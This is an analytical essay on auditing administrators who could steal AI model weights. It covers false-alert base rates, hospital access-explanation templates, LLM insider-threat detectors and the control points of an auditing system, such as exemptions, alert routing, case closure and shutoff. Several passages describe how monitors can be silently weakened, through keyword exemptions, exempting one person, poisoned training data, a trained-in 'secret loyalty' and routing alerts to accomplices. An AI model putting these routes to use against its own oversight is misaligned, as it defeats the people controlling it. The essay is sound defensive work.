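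Nobody can count the improper accesses a model fails to flag, except in a staged test. PetaPixel's *Ex-Facebook Employee Investigated for Downloading 30,000 Private Photos* (2026) reports that London police suspect a former Meta engineer of getting around the company's internal detection to download users' private pictures.

### Base rates and the number of alerts

A false positive rate means little without the number of events it applies to. Kantchelian and colleagues give the example of a company with 10 million events a day, where even a rate of 0.1 percent would produce 10,000 false alerts a day, and analysts would soon ignore them. Published research on insider threats often reports rates around 1 percent, and much of it relies on an artificial dataset whose simulated staff are more predictable than real people.

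The imagined laboratory would get 80 false alerts a day at a false alert rate of 1 percent, 8 at 0.1 percent, and 0.8 at 0.01 percent. If each alert takes half an hour to investigate, one analyst could handle 8 in a morning. The laboratory could therefore set a far lower alert threshold than Google can and catch more misuse, though with more false alerts per event.

But most of those alerts would still be false, however good the model. If b is the share of events that are misuse and f is the false positive rate, then:

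share of alerts that are real = (recall × b) / (recall × b + f × (1 − b))

Suppose one of the laboratory's 2.92 million actions in a year is a theft, and the model has a recall of 50 percent. At a false positive rate of 0.01 percent, the model will raise 292 false alerts over the year and have an even chance of flagging the theft. About 1 in 585 alerts will be real. An analyst who dismissed every alert unread would be wrong at most once a year, so it is hard for analysts to stay careful and hard for a manager to tell a careful analyst from a lazy one.

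Some systems have much higher rates than these. *Explainable Adaptive Zero Trust Framework for AWS with Adversarial Robustness Evaluation* (2026) describes a scheme for scoring access to Amazon's cloud that initially had a false positive rate of 6.7 percent. Administrators doing maintenance after hours caused about a fifth of the false alarms. Giving administrators extra trust during declared maintenance windows, and making similar allowances for travellers and automated software, helped to lower the rate to 4.1 percent. At that rate the laboratory would still get 328 false alerts a day, and it would have given its administrators an exemption. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) reports that exclusions of this sort, which security teams add to silence false positives, accumulate and persist in collections of detection rules.

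Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, measured detectors by how many attacks they found before analysts had seen ten false alerts in a day. The test simulated a company with 200 people and 415,040 events a day, and the attacks included the use of emergency access without an emergency. Detectors that learned each person's and device's normal behaviour found 56 percent of the attacks but raised 317 false alerts a day, which is fewer than one per thousand events. Within the limit of ten false alerts a day, they found only 7 percent.

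Combining weak signals did much better. Canale added weak signals about the same person, or about accounts and devices linked to that person, into one risk score that gave less weight to common signals. Together with carefully tuned rules, this score found 71 percent of attacks within the limit. However, much of the gain came from tuning on known attacks. The method's recall without the limit fell from 97 to 30 percent on ten types of attack that Canale wrote after tuning the rules.

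Detection also gets worse as an organization grows. With ten times as many people and ten times the traffic, the share of attacks that one of the stronger combinations found within the alert limit fell from 62 percent to 32 percent, because there was ten times as much harmless unusual activity to rank against each attack. The simulation also makes detection easier by giving every system complete logs. On real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, first-time logins alone set off 32,000 signals a day, and Canale's methods found the staged intruders within the alert limit only once.

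Google has another system in production, described in *Democratizing ML for Enterprise Security* (Momeni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). It uses deliberately loose rules to collect possible attacks, then a trained classifier to discard most of the false ones. The classifier's threshold is set to fit the number of alerts analysts can investigate each day. The system reduces as many as 250 billion log events a day to a handful of tickets. It looks for attack commands, such as those that hand control of a machine to an outsider, so it does not judge whether a member of staff should have opened a file. The ticket count measures workload, and a threshold chosen to limit workload will miss some attacks, so whoever sets the threshold decides how many are missed.

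Few companies publish what their analysts found when they investigated alerts. *ADR* (2026) reports these findings for a deployed system that monitors the sessions of AI agents instead of staff. Analysts judged 34 percent of its alerts to be real problems and 49 percent to be false. The other 17 percent were real but harmless, mostly caused by the company's own security testers. The share of real problems is much higher than one in 585, probably mainly because the base rate is higher. The most common real problem was an exposed password or key, which happens far more often than an administrator stealing something.

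### Why administrators are a hard case

Facade's main limitation, according to Kantchelian and colleagues, is that it cannot detect malicious actions that look like a person's everyday work. They call it unsuitable for catching an employee who misuses sensitive files relevant to his own job, and Google relies on other defences for that. In the worked example, a storage engineer who opened the weights had a lift of 4, and the lift would be the same if he opened them in order to steal them.

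Administrators with very broad duties are harder still. Lift also equals the share of a person's events that involve a resource, divided by the share of everyone's events that involve it. A backup administrator might touch every system in the same proportions as the company as a whole. If the weights make up 5 percent of his events and 5 percent of everyone's, their lift is 1, and the same holds for every other resource. Because he normally opens everything, lift can't mark any of his accesses as unusual.

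The model also has few people to compare him with. The laboratory's 40 administrators go to the same meetings and probably share a manager, so their descriptions are nearly identical, and the model learns almost nothing when two of them are swapped in training. Adding the records of all other staff would help it tell an administrator from a researcher, but wouldn't help much in telling which administrator was supposed to be repairing which server.

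Much of an administrator's work also falls outside what Facade can score. Facade describes commands typed directly into a machine as an open problem, because a command often has no fixed resource whose past users the model could look up. It describes service accounts, which run automated jobs, as another, because they have no meetings or managers. Administrators use both every day. Momeni and colleagues' system does examine commands, but only for kinds of attack that an engineer has already described.

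Facade keeps one record per person and resource in each two-hour period, so it treats reading one row of a table the same as copying the whole table. Canale's simulation suggests a fairly simple remedy. Large copies that appeared in only one system's log escaped every method within the alert limit until Canale added a check on how much each account normally reads from each table at each hour. That check and a similar one for data copied between sites found 29 of 39 such cases with no extra false alerts. Canale designed the check after seeing the gap, so the result probably overstates how well it would work on new cases, but a company that stores model weights still has good reason to measure how much data each account reads.

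Emergencies can cause both false alarms and missed detections. An honest engineer using break-glass access may open a system for the first time and get a very high score. If several engineers respond to the same outage, Facade will tend to discard their accesses as shared events, including those of any dishonest engineer among them.

A score like this can still catch some administrators. The lift will be low if someone who looks after the office network opens the weights, or if an outsider steals an administrator's password and explores systems that the administrator never uses. Nickolas Sharp's downloads at Ubiquiti would have stood out only if he and his colleagues rarely touched those files. The method is worth having at a company with narrow administrative roles, and splitting broad roles into narrow ones would make it work better.

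The model also depends on the history it learns from. Google found that if enough misuse is mislabelled as ordinary work in the training data, the model fails to detect that misuse, so anyone who can choose or alter the data shares control of the auditing model. Hash chains can show that nobody changed the training records after they entered the log, but not that the people in those records were doing honest work.

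## Checking whether an access had a legitimate reason

Facade gives a storage engineer who opens the model weights the same low score whether he is replacing a failed disk or stealing the file. But if a disk failed, there should be other records of it, such as a monitoring alarm and a ticket asking him to replace it. An auditor can therefore check whether the organisation's records contain a reason for an access, however common or rare that access is.

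Researchers developed this idea in hospitals, which also have to give staff more access than they need. Medical students and junior doctors may change departments every week, and a nurse who can't open a record in an emergency may be unable to treat the patient. Hospitals therefore let many people open records they have no reason to open, and rely on checking the log for abuse afterwards, much as companies do with break-glass access.

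### How an appointment explains an access

Fabbri and LeFevre (2011), in *Explanation-Based Auditing*, observed that a hospital's database usually holds the reason for an access already. Suppose the log shows that Dr Dave opened Alice's record, and the appointments table shows that Alice had an appointment with Dr Dave. A computer can connect the two entries with a simple query:

Log.Patient = Appointments.Patient and Appointments.Doctor = Log.User

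An explanation template is a query that must trace an unbroken path from the patient, through the database, to the person who opened the record. If Dr Dave opened Alice's record, "Alice had an appointment with somebody" fails because it doesn't lead to Dr Dave. A longer path can succeed. If Dr Dave opened Bob's record, for example, the path could be that Bob had an appointment with Dr Mike, who works in the same department as Dr Dave. One template can explain thousands of accesses, and each result is a yes or no that a computer can turn into a sentence for the patient.

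Software can also find the templates. It starts from the patient, extends each path one table at a time, and drops any path that accounts for less than 1 percent of accesses, since extending a path can't make it account for more. Six days of hospital data produced 277 templates, few enough for an administrator to read and approve. But whoever approves them has a good deal of power, because a template that accepted "works in IT" as a reason would exempt the whole IT department from the check.

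### What the Michigan test explained

Fabbri and LeFevre tested the method on a week of logs from the University of Michigan Health System. The logs covered about 4.5 million accesses by 12,000 staff to the records of 124,000 patients. They began with four templates written by hand. An access counted as explained if the patient had an appointment or a visit with the doctor who opened the record, if that doctor had written a document about the patient, or if the same person had opened the record before. Together, the four templates explained 90 percent of accesses.

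Most of that came from people returning to records they had already opened. The other three templates explained only 11 percent of first-time accesses, largely because hospitals book appointments with doctors and not with the nurses who work beside them. The researchers therefore used software to group staff who tended to open the same patients' records. One group clearly matched the cancer centre. With these groups added, the templates explained over 94 percent of all accesses on the seventh day.

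With orders for laboratory tests, medication and X-rays also included in the data, the templates that software had found explained 34 percent of first accesses using only direct links, and 73 percent using the groups as well.

Wider templates also explain more bad accesses. To measure this, Fabbri and LeFevre mixed the real log with an equal number of fake accesses that paired staff and patients at random. With the broadest useful groups, over 90 percent of the accesses the templates explained were real. After the researchers added the extra orders, that share fell to 66 percent, so about a third of the "explained" accesses were random pairs. Random pairs are also easier to detect than some real misuse. If a nurse looked up a neighbour who was a patient on her own ward, the templates would probably explain the access, because she works with the neighbour's doctor. The hospital had no list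 of known misuse, so the study could not measure recall.

The template for repeat visits has a more basic flaw. If a clerk opens a celebrity's record out of curiosity, the template may leave that first access unexplained, yet it accepts it as the reason for every later one. An auditor would do better to judge the first access and apply the same verdict to the later ones.

Even if 94 percent of accesses could be explained all week, up to 270,000 would remain unexplained, far too many for people to read. The departments with the most unexplained accesses included the nurses who help with drips, the anaesthetists, and the paging and information services. The drip nurses work all over the hospital, and the database does not record why they treated a patient. The same problem is worse for system administrators.

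There is little later evidence. *Adoption and Effectiveness of AI-Based Anomaly Detection* (2026) still cites the 94 percent figure, and lists limited context in the logs and a lack of validated metrics among the gaps in early work. Denmark, however, has a national system that checks whether doctors had a reason to open a patient's record. According to *Nationwide citizen access to their health data*, the system looks for a hospital admission, a payment to the patient's general practitioner or a referral to a specialist. If it finds none of these, the patient gets a letter. Auditors also check random samples of the logs, and Denmark finds a few cases of abuse each year, some serious enough to lead to a court sentence.

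The letter is a clever way to add the patient to the chain of auditors, because he knows whether he saw that doctor and can say so without a privileged account. An AI company could similarly notify the person who requested a repair each time an administrator cites that request as the reason for an access.

### From appointments to tickets

The imagined laboratory could write templates to explain its administrators' accesses. An access might count as explained if the administrator was assigned a ticket that names the server, or was on call when the server raised an alarm. If these templates explained 94 percent of the day's 8,000 actions, one person could read the remaining 480 in eight hours.

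But a ticket justifies much less access than an appointment does. A doctor with an appointment can reasonably read most of the patient's record, while an engineer with a ticket to renew a certificate needs only a few commands on one machine. A query can match the server's name to the ticket, but it can't easily be used to tell whether a particular command had anything to do with the certificate. A language model can attempt this because it can read the ticket, the break-glass justification and the commands together.

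Suppose the laboratory's approval service stops working at 03:02 and the monitoring system raises an alarm. At 03:09 the on-call engineer opens the break-glass account and gives her reason as "approval service down, certificate expired". She reads the service's error log, checks the certificate's expiry date, installs a new one, restarts the service, sends a test request and logs out. The model should clear this session because every command fits the stated reason, and the alarm, the on-call rota and the expiry date, none of which she wrote, also support it.

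A month later the service fails in the same way, and a different engineer gives the same reason.

| Time | What the engineer did | Explained by the expired certificate? |
|---|---|---|
| 02:41 | Read the service's error log | Yes |
| 02:44 | Installed a new certificate | Yes |
| 02:46 | Restarted the service | Yes |
| 02:48 | Gave a backup account permission to read the model weights | No |
| 02:50 | Logged out | Yes |

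The outage was real and he was on call, so his access would pass the template check. A language model should detect that renewing a certificate doesn't require changing permissions on the weights. He may still be innocent if, for example, the nightly backup had also failed and he fixed it while he was there. In that case, an analyst should find a failed backup job in the logs.

The administrators under audit write some of the text that the auditing model reads, so the laboratory should trust alarms, rotas and other people's requests more than an engineer's own note. It should require at least one record from these other sources for any access to the model weights.

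### What the language-model studies measured

Four studies give some idea of how well language models can tell from logs whether activity looks like the work of a malicious insider. That task is related to the comparison above, between a stated reason and the commands that followed, but none of the studies tests that comparison.

Three use CERT, a collection of simulated office logs from Carnegie Mellon University that includes scripted insider incidents. Version r4.2 has 1,000 simulated employees and 32 million records, and r5.2 has 2,000 employees and nearly 80 million.

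*RedChronos* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses existing language models without further training. It combines the votes of several models, giving more weight to those that did well in earlier tests, and uses a language model to revise the instructions repeatedly based on examples of right and wrong answers. *DMFI* (Kong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trains its models on labelled incidents. One part scores the text of emails and web pages, another scores a summary of the person's day, and a small network combines the scores.

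In *An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection* (2025), Gelman, Hastings and Kenley did not use the CERT dataset because its records lacked fields they needed. They generated 385 log messages with help from Claude Sonnet 3.7, four of them malicious, and then asked that model and GPT-4o to find the four. In *LLMs for Zero-Shot Threat Detection via Structured Risk Indicators* (2026), Alghamdi, Layeghy and Portmann applied two models to CERT, neither of them trained for this task. The first reads ten events at a time and gives 17 risk scores for behaviors such as working after hours or using a USB drive. The second reads the sequence of scores and labels each group of events harmless or malicious.

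| Study | Test data | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | CERT r4.2 and r5.2, with harmless samples cut to below 20,000 | 98.7% and 99.3% | 2.2% and 1.9% |
| Kong and colleagues | CERT r4.2 and r5.2, with about 8 harmless daily sessions for every 2 malicious ones | 92.9% and 93.8% | 0.9% and 1.1% |
| Gelman and colleagues | 385 synthetic messages, about 1% malicious | 4 of 4 | About 10% (Claude Sonnet 3.7) and 44% (GPT-4o) |
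| Alghamdi and colleagues | 9,571 groups of events from CERT r5.2, 46% malicious | 94.5% | About 86% |

The last figure follows from the study's recall and its precision. Precision, the share of flagged items that are really malicious, was 48.55 percent, only slightly above the 46 percent that flagging everything would have given. In another configuration, the system wrongly flagged 4,490 of 5,161 harmless groups. Showing the model similar past activity by the same person cut this to 3,447 but also lowered recall to 73 percent. The test was unusually hard because all the harmless events came from guilty employees shortly before or after their incidents. The rate of false alarms for innocent staff could be much lower, but the study did not measure it.

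The RedChronos results depend heavily on the choice of model. With the same instructions, Llama 3.3 wrongly flagged 64 percent of harmless samples on r4.2. The headline results are also identical to those of the best single model on each dataset (DeepSeek-V3 on r4.2 and a smaller DeepSeek model on r5.2), so they provide no evidence that voting helped. That smaller model wrongly flagged 16 percent of harmless samples on r4.2, so a model that a company picked using one benchmark could perform poorly on another.

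RedChronos also runs at Xiaohongshu, the Chinese social media company where Li and Zhu worked. Li and colleagues report that it cut the number of log samples security staff there had to analyse by about 90 percent. They give no recall for this deployment. Discarding 90 percent of the samples at random would save as much labour, so the figure doesn't measure how many real incidents the system dismissed.

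The perfect recall in the smallest study is weak evidence too, because finding all four messages is compatible with a true recall of about 40 percent. Repeating the test three times on the same messages adds little. The false positive rates are better established. At a rate of 10 percent per action, the laboratory would get about 800 false alerts a day.

DMFI looks the most practical, partly because it evaluates a person's whole day of activity at once. The laboratory has 40 administrators, so it would need 40 evaluations a day, and a false positive rate of 1 percent would mean one false alert every two or three days. A real company might not achieve that rate.

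### Why results on simulated offices may not carry over

An example in Kong and colleagues' paper shows how artificial the CERT data can be. An employee logs in at night, connects a storage device and visits a WikiLeaks page whose text reads "spy bait bait distort evade". DMFI gives this text a high risk score, but a real administrator copying weights would be unlikely to leave such obvious evidence.

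The detectors were also developed using some information about what the scripted insiders do. Kong and colleagues trained on labelled incidents from the same simulated company, although they tested on different employees. Li and colleagues refined their instructions using 4,000 samples from r4.2, one of the two datasets on which they report results. Alghamdi and colleagues used no labelled examples, but they designed their 17 scores around CERT's documented scenarios and told the second model to look for patterns such as USB use combined with sensitive files. A real company wouldn't have this kind of information about a future theft. Because CERT is public, parts of it may also have been in the language models' training data.

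Details of the test can change the results greatly. For LogGPT, an earlier detector, Li and colleagues report a false positive rate of 18.4 percent on r4.2, while Kong and colleagues report 2.2 percent. The data in all three CERT studies also contained a far higher proportion of misuse than a real workplace would see, where the detectors' precision would be much lower.

The biggest gap in CERT for auditing administrators is that it contains almost nothing to check their reasons for access against. Version r5.2 records logins, devices, files, emails, web visits, decoy files and personality scores, but no tickets or emergency justifications. Kong and colleagues deliberately left "why" out of their summaries because answering it requires information from outside the logs. A useful benchmark for the laboratory would contain real repair sessions with their tickets, and some of those sessions would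 include hidden, staged misuse.

### Whether a score reflects the person or the behaviour

An administrator flagged by such a system will want to know why. Angdembay (2026), in *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?*, examined detectors that learn to predict text records of ordinary working days. The anomaly score is the model's average error in predicting each piece of a new day's text. Some of that text describes what the person did, and the rest is a profile containing calendar details, the person's place in the organisation and simulated personality scores.

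Averaging the surprise of the profile and the behaviour can rank the wrong person highest. If each makes up half the text, an innocent administrator with a rare job might get a surprise of 4 for his profile and 1 for his behaviour, an average of 2.5. A thief with a common job might get 1 and 2, an average of 1.5. The innocent administrator scores higher because his job is rare, although his behaviour was less surprising than the thief's.

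Angdembay measured the effect using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen day of misuse scores higher than a randomly chosen normal day. A value of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect. The usual version compares each insider's days of misuse with everyone's normal days. In the CERT data, 99.5 percent of these comparisons involve two different people. The within-person version compares an insider's days of misuse only with the same insider's normal days, which better matches the decision an investigator faces.

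| Text included in the score | AUROC across everyone | Within-person AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.663 | 0.684 |
| Profile only | 0.464 | 0.523 |
| Behaviour only | 0.843 | 0.851 |

Scoring behaviour alone improved the within-person ranking for 58 of the 70 insiders. This is a large gain for a simple change, but it doesn't show how many false alerts a company would get at any threshold. The score also still depends on the person's profile, which the model reads before it predicts the behaviour. When Angdembay paired a day's behaviour with somebody else's profile, the behaviour became harder to predict, so two administrators who type identical commands could get different scores.

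### When an explanation depends on how it was tested

Some explanations of a flag are based on features, which are patterns of activity among the model's artificial neurons. If a feature is more active on days of misuse, a vendor might call it an "insider threat feature". In one of Angdembay's analyses, the five selected features were active on only 14 of the 73 days of misuse held back for testing, and all 14 days involved the same two people. When the insiders were compared with a different group of employees, many of the selected features changed.

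A researcher can test whether the model uses a set of features by removing them and measuring how much worse its predictions become. In another experiment, removing five features made behaviour on days of misuse harder to predict. But relative to removing five other features, the effect was no larger on those days than on ordinary days. The features helped the model predict behaviour in general, so it would be wrong to call them signs of misconduct.

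Removing anything disturbs the model, so a fair test also needs a control, meaning a change that leaves the features in place but is otherwise as similar as possible to the removal. The choice of control, and therefore the measured effect, depends on how similarity is defined. One standard measure counts a change in every neuron equally, and another counts it relative to the neuron's usual size.

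Angdembay calculated how far the measure must move before the effect disappears, and called this distance the tipping radius:

r* = 2|θ| / (|c₁| + |c₂| + … )

Here θ is the measured effect, and each c is the rate at which θ changes when one neuron's weight in the measure changes. The formula is an approximation, which the study checked by rerunning the models. It assumes that someone adjusts every weight in whichever direction reduces the effect. Suppose there are 400 weights, each adjustment moves the effect by one unit, and the effect is 400 units. Adjusting every weight in the direction that reduces the effect brings it to zero. Adjusting them in random directions typically moves it by only 20 units, the square root of 400, because most of the adjustments cancel each other out.

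In 33 of 34 runs, the tipping radius was at most 18 percent of the distance between the two standard measures. Moving that far in the worst direction removed at least 58 percent of the effect and often erased or reversed it. Random changes of the same size mostly shifted the effect by 11 percent or less, so an ordinary robustness check would have missed the problem.

The result has limits. Finding the worst direction requires knowing the outcome, and switching completely from one standard measure to the other usually changed the size of the effect but not its direction. Only 8 of the 34 runs used detectors trained on security logs, and in those runs the effect was often too small to measure reliably. But a company that tests its own auditing model knows the outcome, so it could choose a control that makes an explanation look strong or worthless. Angdembay recommends choosing the measure beforehand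 and publishing the tipping radius with the result.

### What the accused and the reviewer can rely on

Suppose the laboratory tells the engineer who changed the backup permission that his session activated an insider threat feature. He can fairly ask whose behaviour was used to define the feature, whether his profile affected the score, and how that day compared with his own earlier emergencies. Unless the laboratory has good answers, it should not hold the activation against him. The log entry from 02:48 is much better evidence because he can see it and try to explain it.

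A reviewer is more likely to see reasons written in ordinary English, which Angdembay did not test. The same model that raised the flag writes these reasons, and they can be plausible without describing what led to the flag. The reviewer should therefore treat a written reason as a set of claims to check. "He changed permissions on the weights, and no ticket mentions this" contains two claims she can look up, and if both are true, the session deserves investigation whatever happened inside the model. She has no way to look up a claim such as "The activity suggests an intention to steal."

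The hospital templates avoid this difficulty because the query that produces the verdict is also the explanation. The laboratory could get some of the same reliability by requiring the model to name the record that justifies each access. An ordinary program could then confirm that the record exists, that it names the right person and server, and that someone other than that person wrote it. This would catch an invented ticket, but not a mistake by the model about whether the commands fitted a real ticket. People would also have to read a sample of the sessions that the model cleared, as Danish auditors do with medical records, because the model raises no alert when it accepts a bad excuse.

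## Who sets the alerts, receives them and can switch the system off

Suppose the auditing model correctly flags the engineer who gave a backup account access to the model weights at 02:48. The weights stay at risk until somebody reads the alert and removes the permission. That depends on the people who decide what the auditing model reads, which verdicts become alerts, who receives the alerts and who can close the case. Any of them can make a sound auditing model useless without changing it.

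### Nine controls over an auditing model

| Control | Who usually holds it | What a silent change would do | What trace it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records in scope | Logging engineers and the authors of audit policies | Hide a server, a person or a type of action from the model | An edited policy or filter, and perhaps fewer records |
| Training data | The model's developers, in the company or at a vendor | Teach the model that some kind of misuse is normal | A different dataset, if someone kept a fingerprint of the old one |
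| Model version | Machine-learning engineers or the vendor | Swap in a weaker model, or one with a hidden exemption | A deployment record, and different verdicts on old cases |
| Instructions | Security engineers and analysts | Make the model accept a certain excuse | An edited text, if the company keeps old versions |
| Threshold | The head of the security team | Drop the less obvious misuse below the alert level | A new number in the settings, and fewer alerts |
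| Exemptions | Security administrators, and analysts who want fewer false alerts | Keep one person, folder or keyword from raising any alert | One more line in a list that may already be long |
| Alert routing | Security administrators | Send the alert to the suspect, a friend or an unread mailbox | A changed list of recipients |
| Case closure | Analysts and investigators | Record a correct alert as harmless | A closed case with a name and usually a reason |
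| Off switch | Platform administrators, and whoever pays for the computing | Stop all new alerts | An entry in a log, and a silence that resembles a quiet week |

Security teams routinely raise thresholds and add exemptions to reduce false alerts, so a dishonest change can look like ordinary work. If someone raised the threshold enough to cut the imagined laboratory's false alerts from 80 a day to 8, the analysts would wonder why. But exempting one of the 40 administrators would remove only about two a day, and nobody would notice because the daily total typically varies by about nine (the square root of 80) through chance alone.

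Anyone who opens the list of exemptions in the settings can read it, but the list does not show a secret loyalty, which is a disposition to serve a particular person that has been trained into the model.

### How Microsoft Purview divides the controls

Microsoft Purview Insider Risk Management scores what office staff do with files, emails and devices, and raises alerts about risky behaviour. Microsoft publishes the product's permissions in enough detail to show how a real system divides control over setting alerts, receiving them and switching it off, though it did not design the product to guard model weights.

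Customers assign staff to six role groups. According to Microsoft, the Admins group can change policies and settings but cannot open alerts. Analysts and Investigators can open alerts and cases but have no general permission to change the settings. Auditors can read the log of the other groups' actions. Approvers decide on requests to capture a person's screen activity as evidence.

That division is sensible, but customers don't have to use it. The sixth group holds all of these powers, so one member could add an exemption, dismiss an alert and be the only person who reads the log of both. Microsoft lets a customer put everyone in this group. A global administrator, who has the top account in the customer's Microsoft cloud, can also assign people to any of the groups. This is the worst weakness for the laboratory, because the administrators under audit could choose their auditors.

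The powers to investigate and configure also overlap. A customer can let analysts who are reviewing an alert change a threshold or set a policy to ignore a type of activity. An update that Microsoft (2026) scheduled for February and March let analysts deploy and manage the product's AI triage agent, which sorts alerts by urgency. Microsoft presented this as a way to save administrators' time. Customers can still separate the two jobs, but only by creating custom role groups.

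### Exemptions, special reviewers and the vendor

Microsoft's *Set up global exclusions for Insider Risk Management policies* explains how to stop the product from scoring certain web domains, folders, file types and SharePoint sites. A customer can also list up to 500 keywords, and the product then ignores activity with any file whose name or path contains one of them. If a company excluded the word "backup" to silence alerts about a nightly job, a thief could put that word in the name of the file he wanted to copy. As a partial safeguard, the product can still display an excluded event that belongs to a suspicious sequence, such as disguising a file before moving it.

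Exemptions can also cover people. Microsoft announced in a customer notice, *Insider Risk Management* (2025), that administrators could exclude chosen users and groups from a policy. This is useful because a security tester who regularly stages attacks would otherwise fill the queue with alerts.

An administrator can choose who sees the alerts about a person without removing that person from audit. Microsoft's *Prioritize user groups for insider risk management policies* gives the example of a confidential project whose staff should not appear in the usual analysts' queue. The customer puts them in a special group and names two reviewers who can see their alerts. Microsoft says members of the Admins group can create such groups but cannot open alerts themselves. An AI company would have an obvious use for such a group in its most secret research, but an administrator could also easily use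 one to send all alerts about a few people to two of their friends.

The vendor also has control over the system. In a second notice titled *Insider Risk Management* (2025), Microsoft said it would temporarily stop customers from adding instructions to the triage agent, and that the agent would not follow existing ones in the meantime. A customer who relied on such an instruction would have lost it without changing anything. Microsoft announced this change, but customers would find it hard to detect an unannounced one.

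Switching the agent off takes a few clicks. Microsoft says a deactivated agent stops triaging alerts but remains installed. Microsoft also says the agent needs computing units that the customer has to provide. Someone with no security role could therefore stop it by cutting the budget for those units.

### What the log of changes can prove

These powers would be much more dangerous without a record of their use. Microsoft's *Review activities with the Insider Risk Management audit log* describes a log that customers cannot disable. It records who changed policies, settings, alerts and cases, and when, along with the previous value for some settings. This log is separate from the general Microsoft 365 log, so turning that one off does not affect it.

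The log deletes entries after 180 days. If an administrator exempted a colleague in January, the exemption could still be in effect in August, but the log would no longer show who had added it. An auditor therefore has to export the log regularly and compare the exports with the current settings. Someone outside the security team should do this, because otherwise the people who change the settings may be the only ones who see the changes.

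The triage agent can make the log harder to interpret if it runs under the identity of the person who set it up. The system then attributes the agent's actions to that person, and an investigator might be unable to tell whether the person or the agent acted. A customer can instead give the agent its own identity, which Microsoft recommends.

Turning the auditing off can also leave indirect signs. According to Microsoft's *Create and manage insider risk management policies*, the product warns administrators when a policy covers no users, has no active indicators or has not generated any alerts. These warnings would reveal a clumsy attempt to disable a policy, but not the removal of one administrator from a policy that covers 40. They also go to people who can edit the policy.

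### One alert, from flag to decision

In the laboratory, the auditing model flags the permission change at 02:49. It reports that the engineer gave a backup account access to the weights, and that it found no ticket or failed backup to explain this. The alert goes to the security queue. If the laboratory has an analyst on duty at night, she can remove the permission within minutes, and can easily restore it if the engineer turns out to be innocent. If nobody reads the alert until nine, the backup account can read the weights for another six hours.

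She then checks the model's claims. The backup system shows that the nightly job ran normally, and the ticket system has no request about the weights. She asks the engineer, who says his manager told him to prepare for a storage move, and the manager confirms this.

The manager gave his confirmation after the alert, and he might be protecting a good engineer, hiding his own carelessness or taking part in the theft. An honest analyst might well accept his word and close the case, since managers usually know what they have asked for. She needs a record of the request from before 02:48, or confirmation from the team that would carry out the move. If neither exists, she should pass the case to someone who doesn't report to the manager.

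If the manager can close the case himself, he can select "expected activity", restore the permission and write a plausible note. The weights are then exposed again, even though neither the model nor the analyst made a mistake.

The chance of catching a given act of misuse is the product of three probabilities:

chance of a catch = recall × chance that an independent person gets the alert × chance that this person acts on it

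If the model flags 90 percent of misconduct, each alert has a 95 percent chance of reaching someone independent, and that person has an 80 percent chance of acting on it, then an independent person acts on about 68 percent of misconduct (0.90 × 0.95 × 0.80). A model that flagged all misconduct would raise this to 76 percent. If alerts always go to the person flagged or that person's manager, who can close them, the share falls to zero, whatever the model's recall.

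Real products allow similar arrangements. Microsoft's *Investigate insider risk management activities* says that analysts can assign alerts to themselves, and it mentions no rule against taking alerts about their own conduct. They can dismiss up to 400 alerts at once, which would be five days' worth in the laboratory. Purview also combines a person's risky activities into a single alert, so an analyst who dismisses it because of one harmless item may dismiss a serious one with it.

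Purview deletes an alert after 120 days if nobody has reviewed it, so a dishonest analyst might be able to get rid of an alert by ignoring it, without having to dismiss it. Purview also deletes resolved cases 120 days after they close.

Closing a case leaves evidence for a while. Microsoft's *Take action on insider risk management cases* says that investigators must resolve a case as either benign or a confirmed violation, and that nobody can edit or delete the notes. Microsoft's *Insider Risk Management*, a notice about a newer feature, describes automatic notes that record changes in an alert's status and who was investigating it. These notes would help a later inquiry into the laboratory's manager if someone had reason to open one in time. The company could also export alerts, which Microsoft supports, to a separate system that the manager cannot access.

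Purview has an option to notify a manager automatically when one of their staff has an alert. This is useful if the manager is honest, but it tips off a manager who is involved in the theft. Nickolas Sharp had the same advantage when he served on the Ubiquiti team responding to his own data theft.

### Tired reviewers and reviewers who trust the machine

Even an independent reviewer may not act on a correct alert. In a product demonstration, Microsoft said that organisations log an average of 66 new alerts a day and leave nearly a third uninvestigated because of the effort involved. That would be roughly 8,000 uninvestigated alerts a year. Microsoft was promoting an AI agent to solve this problem, so its figures are weak evidence for the exact rate.

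Medicine has better measurements of how people respond to alerts. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006) reviewed studies of the warnings doctors see when they prescribe drugs, and found that doctors overrode between 49 and 96 percent of them. Many of these overrides were reasonable because the warnings were irrelevant. But a long run of false alarms also makes it hard to stay careful, and the laboratory's analysts would have the same problem.

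Performance measures can make this worse. Purview shows the share of handled alerts that analysts confirmed as real. With one real alert in 585, as in the earlier example, the laboratory would score below 0.2 percent. A manager who wanted a better score would raise the threshold or add exemptions, and both would make a theft easier to miss.

The opposite mistake is to trust the machine too much. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80 percent of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20 percent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82 and 46 percent. Experience helped, but not enough to make the human check reliable.

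Radiologists and security analysts do different work, so these numbers won't carry over directly. The likely effect on an audit is still worrying, because the most harmful wrong advice is that an alert doesn't matter. Purview's triage agent sorts alerts into groups that include "needs attention" and "less urgent". If it marked the alert about the backup permission "less urgent", a busy analyst might never open it. Microsoft tells customers to manually review alerts the agent couldn't evaluate, but this doesn't help with alerts it evaluated wrongly.

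Anthropic's reviewers made the opposite mistake when they dismissed correct warnings about training environments as false positives. A company could have both problems at once if its staff distrust the first model's alerts because most are false, but trust the second model's ranking because it saves them work.

### Zero Trust and the tenders in Zhejiang

Governments were using AI to look for corrupt officials before AI companies considered using it on administrators. In 2019, Chen's *Is China’s corruption-busting AI system ‘Zero Trust’ being turned off* described a Chinese system that compared data from many sources about government employees' work and private lives. It had helped catch 8,721 officials, although the government had restricted it to 30 counties and cities. Officials resisted it, and some local governments reportedly switched it off.

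Officials may have resisted Zero Trust because it was "too efficient", as the article's headline suggests, but they would also resist a system that made false accusations or searched their families' finances without good reason. The count of officials caught does not show how many were wrongly flagged, so it cannot settle which explanation is better. The case does show that a system can find a great deal of misconduct and still depend on the consent of the people it examines.

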